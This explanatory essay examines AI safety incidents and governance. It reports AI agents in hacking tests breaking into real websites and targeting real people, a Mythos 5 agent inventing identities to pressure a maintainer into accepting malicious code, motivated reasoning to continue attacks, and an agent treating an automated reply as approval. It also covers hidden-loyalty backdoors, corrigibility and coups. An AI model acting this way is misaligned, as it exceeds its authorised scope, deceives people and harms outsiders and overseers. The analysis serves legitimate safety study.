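OpenAI (2026) reports a very similar case. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website whose name matched a fictional target. Irregular had again told the model that it had no internet access, and the connection was again open by mistake. The exercise may even have been the same one Opus 4.7 was doing. When models from two developers do the same thing in the same faulty setting, the setting probably matters more than who trained them.

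Irregular also reported related incidents at other labs, which OpenAI does not name. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) lists Meta and Google among the companies that have disclosed unwanted behaviour by their agents. Kumari (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that an incident with Meta's Muse Spark model was among those that exposed weak testing environments and access controls.

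### Misled or misaligned

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. That is a fair description of how each one began. Anthropic had told the models to attack something and had given them false information about where they were, so their early steps count as mistakes under the Google DeepMind scheme. Anthropic's description fits the later steps less well. After Opus 4.7 had written that a system was real, its attack no longer counted as a mistake made for lack of information.

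The operators could have prevented every one of these break-ins by closing the connection. Anthropic also thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had clearly listed which systems were in scope.

The models used basic methods against weaknesses such as poor passwords, so somewhat less hacking ability would have changed little. Better judgement would have helped more. Anthropic points out that only its newest model stopped, which is consistent with more advanced models behaving better. But it also warns that these were three isolated cases, and the evidence of the newest model's good behaviour comes from a single run.

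Slower models would not have given anyone a useful chance to intervene, because nobody was watching. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not find them until 24 July. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. Speed may have mattered for the research model, however, since a person is unlikely to try 9,000 targets by hand after failing to reach the right one.

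### An open connection on purpose

On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public admission, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) started a hacking test in which it deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, for the same reason as OpenAI.

The agents had to break into three connected simulated networks. OpenAI says the instructions listed the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits, but not which uses of the internet were allowed. Unlike the models in Irregular's tests, these agents had a connection that their operator knew about.

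AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer refused to accept the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

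Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, across nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. These totals are a poor basis for comparing the models, because one run can contain many actions and AISI ran some models more often than others.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
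| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The runs were not independent. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and it left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Sol's one bad run also involved an access token that another company's agent had left in public. If the runs had been independent and the two models equally likely to go wrong, Sol would have had at most one of the ten bad runs only about 2% of the time. But if only three of the nine bad Mythos 5 runs would have gone wrong without such leftovers, 7% of Mythos 5's runs would have gone wrong, and chance could easily explain the difference from Sol's 3%.

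The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaves in one run out of ten has a 39% chance of completing nine runs without misbehaving.

Some of the instructions were also faulty and led agents to believe they could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. OpenAI's impossible tasks had a similar effect. The faulty instructions can't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly.

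The programmer Simon Willison attributed the attack to the operator, writing that AISI "accidentally attacked other companies". AISI accepts much of the responsibility. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff shut everything down within an hour.

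This carelessness differs from that in the Irregular cases, where Anthropic didn't know that the connection was open. AISI knew its connection was open and had a reason for it, but the reason dated from when models could do less with a connection.

### Telling the model that the target is real

In a follow-up published in October, AISI tested whether Mythos 5 attacked real people because it thought they were simulated. AISI gave the model a summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. The researchers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. If the mistaken belief had caused the attacks, these edits should have stopped them, but the model attacked just as often, according to The Indian Express.

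When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the attack would do harm, it often answered that it would, then went ahead with it. Its reasoning frequently described real targets as simulated, but AISI never saw it describe a simulated target as real. Honest confusion would probably have produced some errors in both directions. AISI calls this pattern motivated reasoning, meaning the model's arguments tended to favour whatever conclusion let it continue the task.

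Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the original record. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of its replays, while three other models did so in 0–13% of theirs. Every replay started from a situation that had already led to an attack, so the 83% is not a measure of how often Mythos 5 attacks strangers in general. The comparison between models is more useful because they all started from the same point.

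These results weaken Anthropic's explanation from July. A false statement about the internet may well have started the earlier incidents, but correcting it would not reliably have ended them, at least with Mythos 5. The results also count against the idea that more advanced models behave better, because AISI found motivated reasoning more often in Mythos 5 than in Anthropic's less capable models.

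### The same simulation for every model

In September, AISI tested three OpenAI models in a full simulation of a similar situation, where they could not reach anyone real. It again switched off the filters against hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

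Because the setting was the same for all three, differences in permissions or instructions can't explain why Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's. The difference must come from the models themselves, apart from chance. But it could be a difference in propensity, in capability or in both, since a model has to attempt an attack and also succeed:

share of runs with a completed attack = (share with an attempt) × (share of attempts that succeed).

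Suppose, with invented numbers, that both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and that Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%. They would complete attacks in about 6% and 29% of runs, respectively. Astra would then be much more capable than Sol but no more inclined to attack. AISI says Astra also carried out unsanctioned activities in general at a higher rate, so inclination probably explains part of the difference, but the completion rates alone don't show how much.

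Holding the setting fixed also means that the tests can compare models but can't show how much the setting contributes to their behavior. AISI did vary one thing, by rewriting the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

The ranking can reverse in another setting. OpenAI ran both models on more than 54,000 tasks from its own use of Codex, its coding agent, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI has an interest in a good result for its new product, but the two findings are compatible, because a model could easily behave better in ordinary work and worse when it is stuck. OpenAI simulated its staff's coding work, while AISI set a hacking task and, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*,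 first gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts.

AISI names the model's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation. This could bias the result either way, since a model that notices the simulation might attack because nobody can get hurt, or behave well because it expects to be judged.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A person replying could have said no, but someone who leaves an agent to work overnight with a vague instruction to use its judgement gives it much the same answer as the automated reply.

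### Power that people hand over

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think people should worry less about what AI systems can do and more about what people let them do. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes a system's capability from its power, or its ability to change its surroundings. A system can become more capable without becoming more powerful, provided people control what it can access. On this view, the main defences lie outside the model, in narrow permissions, monitoring and ways to shut a system down.

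They also expect people to hand over power gradually. In one of their examples, someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it, so nobody would put such a system in charge of anything important.

The misconfigured tests support the first part of this argument. The Claude models could not have harmed three organisations through a closed connection, whatever they were inclined to do. Similarly, a narrower token would probably have saved the PocketOS database. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) describes a later setup error at AISI that gave two models more access to a simulated company network than the researchers intended. The error made the result harder to interpret, but it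 put no outsider at risk because internet access was off.

The second part looks weaker. A safety test is a minor setting where people are supposed to check a system before trusting it with more, but in these cases the operators had already given it a route to the whole internet, some without knowing it.

### Pressure to grant more

One objection is that competition pushes people to give AI systems power before there is evidence that they can be trusted with it. If an agent stops for approval 50 times a day and each approval takes two minutes, someone spends 100 minutes a day approving its actions. A competitor that removes the approvals saves that time.

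A firm can calculate its own costs correctly and still make a choice that is harmful overall, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose removing the approvals saves a firm $1 million a year but creates a 1% yearly chance of an accident that costs $200 million. The expected cost is $2 million a year, twice what the firm saves. But if the firm would pay only $20 million of the damage and other people would pay the rest, its own expected cost is $200,000 a year, and it comes out $800,000 ahead. Legal duties on organisations that deploy agents could change that calculation.

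Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about markets, and self-driving cars partly support their view. Cruise lost its permit to carry passengers without a driver in California after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the service. Waymo, which had a better safety record, kept expanding. But customers can only punish carelessness they know about. A car crash is usually easy to see and to trace to a company, whereas the organisations that Claude broke into did not know that anything had happened until Anthropic told them.

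Even people who work on safety feel a milder form of this pressure. AISI opened the connection because real attackers have one, and a test without it might have underestimated what the models could do. AISI says such choices were common practice in testing advanced models.

### Access that nobody granted

The other objection is that a capable system can gain access that nobody gave it. OpenAI's agents did this in July when they escaped their test environment. In September, according to Help Net Security, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files.

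AISI's agents never tried to break out of their secure environment, but some of them used the access they had to seek more. The invented identities were an attempt to get a person to grant access that AISI had not. The attempt failed because the reviewer was careful, but a more persuasive model might have succeeded with a less careful reviewer.

It is hard to treat granted power as something the operator alone sets, because a more capable model can do more with the same permission. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. An earlier model may have been able to do little more than that, but Mythos 5 could use the same access to write code for strangers' projects, open accounts and argue with a maintainer.

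## A few people commanding obedient AI

Most of the harm in the safety tests came from AI systems doing things their operators did not want. A perfectly obedient system would not have that problem, but it would carry out a bad order as reliably as a good one.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), writing for Forethought, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or one person, seize power in an established democracy. They call this an AI-enabled coup. In their scenario, the AI systems work as intended, and the danger comes from the people who direct them.

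### Why rulers have needed other people

Every ruler so far has needed soldiers and officials to guard buildings, arrest opponents and run ministries, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

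Suppose, using invented numbers, that a coup needs 20 officers and each has an independent 90% chance of going along with it. The chance that all 20 do is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If obedient AI systems replace 18 of them, the plotter needs only two people, and the chance rises to 81%. Real officers' choices are not independent, because they watch one another. One refusal can lead to many, and fear can spread obedience. Still, replacing officers with obedient AI leaves fewer people who might stop the coup.

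If AI becomes able to do the work of soldiers and officials, leaders would have ordinary reasons to replace them, such as saving money or keeping up with a rival's army. This could remove the check on leaders' power without anyone planning it, and someone who controls the systems would then only need to give the order.

### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three routes to a coup. In the most open one, a head of state or military leader replaces people with AI systems loyal only to that leader. A government can do this publicly by presenting it as a way to make the chain of command more reliable.

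This route depends on machines that do not yet exist. No country has a robot army that can patrol cities, repair itself and keep itself supplied, or AI systems that can run a whole state. Automated surveillance is much closer, since current models can read and sort large numbers of messages, which once took many informers and clerks.

In another route, someone who controls a system's training gives it a hidden loyalty to them. The system behaves normally in tests, the army buys it, and it later helps that person take over. If AI systems eventually do most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on to each new generation.

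Experiments have already produced a crude version of secret loyalty. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. But responding to a fixed trigger is much easier than being loyal. A secretly loyal system would have to recognise opportunities its master had not foreseen and hide its purpose through years of use. Nobody has publicly shown that a model can do this.

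Hidden loyalty is also hard to classify under the Google DeepMind scheme, because if the head of the company planted it, it's unclear whose intention counts as the developer's.

The remaining route is exclusive access, in which a few people in a company or government keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and political strategy until they are powerful enough to take over. Developers already use new models internally before releasing them, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. No known system is good enough at all those tasks to turn a private lead into control of a country. The main reason to expect such a system is that AI research may speed itself up, which could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one.

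In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the first country to build AGI could completely dominate the others. They still count misuse of obedient AGI as a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. They also warn that a country might start a war just because it believed a rival was about to gain such dominance.

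Their doubt is more reassuring about world conquest than about coups. A would-be conqueror has to defeat rival countries that have their own armies and perhaps nuclear weapons, while someone plotting a coup only has to overcome domestic institutions, which may depend on the same AI systems.

The counterfactual test shows fairly clearly that, on all three routes, a plotter with less able systems would need people's help again. A different person in command might never attempt a coup, but their successor would inherit the same systems. Slower systems would make little difference under open or hidden loyalty, because a robot guard that took a minute to respond would still follow orders. Under exclusive access, slower AI research would give everyone else more time to catch up.

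A plotter who replaced the army with AI would also be taking a risk, because no army would be left to stop the AI if it disobeyed. OpenAI did not intend its prototype to attack Hugging Face, so a plotter could easily be wrong about what a system had learned in training.

### Whether alignment makes misuse easier

Developers try to align AI systems, which roughly means getting them to do what their designers or users want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. A would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with a system that keeps pursuing its own goals, so alignment makes the system useful to the dictator too.

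Two techniques that give developers fine control over a model's behaviour work just as well for someone with bad intentions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. In representation engineering, developers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty or power-seeking, then strengthen or weaken them.

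Training a model to refuse harmful requests should reduce misuse, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a small amount of further training can undo this. Ordinary users usually can't retrain a model, but its developer can, as can a government that controls the developer or a thief with a copy. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit their conclusion is speculative, because it covers only a few techniques and concerns AGI, which nobody has built.

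The philosopher Simon Friederich makes the trade-off look unavoidable by defining a completely aligned system as one that does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on whose goals the system serves. A system aligned with one general puts everyone else at risk, but if it gave weight to everybody's interests, there would be no excluded group for the general to harm.

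They also distinguish a system that shares people's current goals from one that follows their goals as they change. A system that shares only a leader's current goals would stop serving that leader if he later became a tyrant, but it would also stop serving people who changed their minds for good reasons. Alignment can also be partial, so a system could in principle be well behaved enough not to seize power itself, but not obedient enough to seize it for someone else.

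These replies show that the trade-off is not inevitable, but it is still hard to avoid. Whoever can retrain a system can change whose goals it serves, even if it once served everybody. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore put much of their hope in measures outside the model. External risk assessments, clear liability for harm and less competition between developers could reduce the risks of both misuse and AI takeover. Among technical methods, they favour research that makes a model's good behaviour harder to disrupt, and perhaps ways to limit the damage a system can do even when its goals are bad.

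### An order to fire on a crowd

Suppose an AI system controls armed drones, and a general orders it to fire on peaceful demonstrators. If it refuses, it does what the KGB officers did in 1991. Suppose another general then gives it a lawful order to stop gunmen who are shooting at the same crowd. If the system mistakes this order for an unlawful one and refuses, people die because the general could not control it.

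The system can't tell the two generals apart by what they say, because the bad one will also claim there are gunmen in the crowd. A false briefing could mislead it, as one misled the models in Anthropic's misconfigured tests.

The example supports the argument about coups, but soldiers decide separately, while a thousand copies of one model given the same order will mostly make the same decision. Reliable refusal would therefore stop the whole force at once, but a single flaw in how the model refuses would give the bad general control of all the copies.

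It also supports the claim that there is a trade-off, although how large it is depends on what the system does after refusing. A system that took over the drones and acted on its own judgement would be very dangerous if that judgement were wrong. A system that only stopped, reported the order and left the job to people would delay the good general, while the bad general would have to find people willing to fire, which is the difficulty that AI had removed. This works only while the army still has enough people to do the job, and in missile defence even a few seconds' delay could be fatal.

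The hardest part is corrigibility, which means people can correct a system or shut it down. Safety researchers want it so that a system with bad goals can't resist correction. But as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note, people who can correct a system can also repurpose it. If the drones refuse to attack the crowd, the bad general might be able to retrain them overnight to obey.

Separate rules for shutdown and retraining would ease that problem. Any commander could switch the drones off, which is the most important form of control, but changing what they refuse to do would require the agreement of several people, including some outside the army. A commander who wanted to misuse the drones would then need accomplices again.

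### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

In 2026 a dispute over limits on military AI reached the US courts. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had been using Claude since March 2025. According to Anthropic's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department asked in September 2025 to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

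Both uses matter to the argument about coups, because mass surveillance can replace informers and autonomous weapons can replace soldiers. But the dispute was about a supplier's contract, and nobody involved accused the department of planning a coup.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute using the appeals court's opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label usually given to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. The label let the department remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it on department work.

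The department argues that it can't depend on a weapon or planning tool whose maker may object to a lawful mission. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, reports that the government had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible operation would violate its terms. The department feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during a mission. There is also a democratic argument for its position, since voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company.

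Anthropic argues that it disclosed its limits openly and that the government punished it for its views on AI safety. It also argues that Congress wrote the law for hostile foreign actors, and that the department did not give it the notice and chance to respond that the law requires. Anthropic says the defense secretary will have "virtually unchecked power" over contractors if the designation stands, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

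The department and Anthropic describe the limits differently. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, complaining in November that Anthropic forbids "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two bans Anthropic says it kept. Freedom Bunker also cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Claude was evidently useful there, but it could still refuse at a bad moment.

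### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how both rulings can stand. The law in the San Francisco case covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person", so the Washington majority did not require a hostile motive. The majority also found that the department had broken the law's rules on advance notice, but that this did not affect the outcome.

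The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to block work the department considered authorised. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

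Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November. Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

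The department's fear is a good reason to buy another model for missions where a refusal could lead to deaths, but a weaker reason to apply a label associated with hostile suppliers to a company that stated its limits in advance. However, the majority accepted that no milder measure would have dealt with the risk.

The case also differs from the example of the unlawful order. "All lawful uses" does not include firing on peaceful demonstrators, so the department could accept a system that refuses to do that. The disagreement is about uses that may be legal but still dangerous. For instance, US agencies can already buy some personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it much easier to combine such data into detailed profiles. A promise to stay within the law may not protect people from this kind of profiling.

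OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can set limits of this kind and still do military work. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its contracts with the department forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. These sound very close to the limits Anthropic wanted. Differences in the exact wording and in how each company enforces its limits may explain why the department treated the two companies differently. OpenAI also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, which would leave less for companies and generals to settle in private.

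### Legal limits inside the system

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. Developers would train models to follow this rule and apply it to their own staff as well as to customers. Governments would require military systems to follow the law, much as US soldiers must obey lawful orders but not plainly unlawful ones.

Such a rule works best against a sudden and obvious crime, like an order to arrest the legislature. It is much weaker against a leader who takes power gradually, using emergency decrees and friendly judges to make each step legal. A system that accepts the leader's own lawyers as the final authority would offer little protection. Lawmakers would have to specify in advance whose interpretation of the law counts and what the system should do while a court is deciding.

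The law would also have to protect the rule. Otherwise a leader could order the developer to remove it by retraining the AI, as the bad general could with the drones. That would be harder to do in secret if several people had to approve each change and the legislature could inspect a record of the changes.

### Sharing access

If a legislature had AI systems comparable to the executive's, it could analyse the executive's spending, surveillance and military orders quickly enough to object. Courts and inspectors could do the same. Giving these institutions access would require money, trained staff and a law to prevent the executive from cutting it off.

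Governments can also buy critical systems from several suppliers. If a coup needs three separately built AI systems to obey, and each has an independent 30% chance of obeying, the chance that all three obey is 0.3^3, or 2.7%. Using several suppliers protects less if they train their models in similar ways, because the models might share a weakness. For example, models from OpenAI and Anthropic both broke into real websites whose names matched fictional targets.

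Having several suppliers would also address part of the department's complaint, because no single company could stop a mission by refusing. Excluding Anthropic leaves the military with one fewer supplier. The department might have served both purposes by keeping Anthropic for work where a refusal would do little harm, though it would still have had to keep Claude's output out of its most urgent missions.

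Sharing a model gives outside attackers more copies to steal. Publishing its parameters, the most extreme form of sharing, prevents a monopoly on that model but also lets anyone with enough chips retrain it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this could sometimes reduce one risk while increasing another. Giving a few public institutions controlled access should largely prevent a monopoly, with much less risk of theft.

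### Looking for hidden loyalties

A rule against coups won't work if the model has a hidden loyalty that overrides it, so Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want independent auditors to look for such loyalties. Auditors can test how a model behaves in unusual situations, search its training data for suspicious examples and examine what happens inside the model.

There is some evidence that auditors can find a model's hidden objective. In an experiment published in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue one and asked four teams to identify it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and had no access to its parameters or training data, failed. The result suggests that auditors need far more access than customers have, but the experiment involved only four teams and one artificial example, and a skilled plotter would hide a model's loyalty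 more carefully.

Outside auditors don't always get the access they need. Those who investigated the Hugging Face attack could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, which an auditor looking for a hidden loyalty would need to study. They also had one of the models involved read most of the records, and a secretly loyal model would be a poor choice for that job.

An audit also has to cover the version the army uses, because someone could retrain the model after it passes. Auditors can check that the installed copy matches the model they audited by comparing digital fingerprints of the two sets of parameters, since changing even one parameter should change the fingerprint.

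OpenAI told California's governor in October that it supports requiring annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast. An annual audit could miss a loyalty that someone trained into a model the following week, so an army would need a new audit after every change to the model's training.

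## Which safeguards answer which source of danger

An audit for hidden loyalties makes sense if the main worry is the people who control a system. Company policies and AI laws more often start from capability, because a developer can test what a model can do before it harms anyone, while predicting who will use the model, and for what, is much harder.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer plans to add safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies, reports that eight companies also describe conditions under which they would halt development.

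The table shows the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Company | Misuse | Systems acting against their developer | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known and new chemical or biological weapons | Systems with enough access and ability to commit serious sabotage | Replacing its research staff, or doubling the pace of progress |
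| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking | No separate threshold, though it studies some of the abilities involved | AI that improves AI |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, manipulation | Stealth and awareness of its own situation | Speeding up AI progress, or replacing any team of AI researchers |

Some of these thresholds depend on more than capability. Anthropic's sabotage threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A company could therefore keep a model below the threshold by giving it less access.

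Anthropic's research threshold partly measures the pace of development. One way to meet it is for AI to double the rate of progress, so that two normal years' progress happens in one. In Anthropic's example, extra computing power and better algorithms together make training nine times as effective over a normal year. At double the rate, they would make it 81 times as effective.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the company's overall progress, according to the filing as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. As Zinner notes, both statements can be true. Acting on a forecast leaves more time to prepare safeguards,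 but a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result.

Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the research threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It recommends a stronger standard for the industry. Developers should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would get little help in causing a catastrophe, and their controls should also bind the chief executive. This would help guard against a coup by people with exclusive access. But Anthropic does not promise to follow its industry recommendations if other developers don't, for much the same reason that it doubts a pause by a single company would help.

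OpenAI bases its safeguards on two levels of capability. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its Astra model. It then required its strictest security for work on Astra and monitored all use of Astra with tools.

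That decision affected Astra well before its release. The timing matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also still internal. A critique from a year earlier, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had pointed out a related gap: only the hacking category triggered safeguards against misalignment, so a model with bad propensities but modest hacking ability might not have triggered them. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it needed a broader approach and would revise the framework.

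Google DeepMind added lower "tracked" levels in April 2026, for risks that are significant but not severe. It also considers how fast harm would spread, and recommends against very costly security for highly manipulative models partly because it expects the harm to develop more slowly. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new version an improvement but says it still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

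All three companies take their competitors into account. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Google DeepMind considers whether other public models have the same abilities and weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, because a criminal who can already use one such model gains little from another. But if every company reasons this way, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them.

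### Training compute as a substitute

The EU's AI Act avoids some of these judgements by presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the same rules to models below the threshold.

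Counting operations has a practical advantage because a developer can estimate the total before training begins, and nobody has to agree first on how to test for dangerous abilities.

The training-compute threshold becomes a worse guide to capability as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations by using about 3.3 × 10^24 a year later and 1.1 × 10^24 a year after that. The newer models would be just as capable but fall below the threshold. The threshold also doesn't account for what happens after training. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, extra running time let one model complete tasks six times as long.

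Training compute is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to examine, but a poor way to decide how dangerous they are.

### Checks and duties for operators

Developers can check who their customers are and give some more access than others. Anthropic lets trusted users bypass some of its filters. In a 2024 plan that it still publishes (Anthropic, 2026), the company proposed judging these users on their overall trustworthiness and on whether their use of the model was beneficial.

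Developers also set rules for careful customers. Since November 2026, Anthropic has required organisations that use Claude for high-risk work in health, law or finance to have a person who can review and change its recommendations, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*. Anthropic can cut off customers that don't comply, but it can't easily see whether the reviewer reads what they approve.

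The AI Act puts similar duties on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work. Deployers of a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained people with the authority to oversee it, monitor its performance and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system seems to pose a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

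These duties have not started yet. They were due in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and sorting emergency patients, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into certain regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Liability makes a careless organisation pay for harm afterwards. The firm in the earlier example saved $1 million a year by removing human approvals, but created a 1% yearly chance of a $200 million accident. Removing the approvals stops being profitable once the firm expects an accident to cost it more than $100 million. A firm with only $50 million could go bankrupt before paying that much, so liability alone would not make removing approvals unprofitable. Compulsory insurance could, if the insurer charged firms more for operating without them.

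New EU product liability rules, which apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. People injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The rules would not help a company like PocketOS, because they cover only people and exclude data used for professional purposes.

### Limits on running speed

The AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, don't limit how fast AI systems run, how many actions they take per second or how many copies a company runs. They also don't require a delay before a dangerous action. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, but this deadline only limits how long people take to respond.

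The AI Act's closest safeguard against the danger from speed is its requirement that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, but it doesn't specify how quickly they must do so. EU financial rules go further by requiring trading firms to be able to cancel all their orders immediately and to limit repeated automated orders, whether or not the trading program uses AI.

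Amodei has proposed a required delay, but it would slow development rather than a finished system. For now, most limits on running speed come from companies. Developers commonly cap how many requests a customer can send per minute, which limits throughput but does little against someone with hundreds of accounts.

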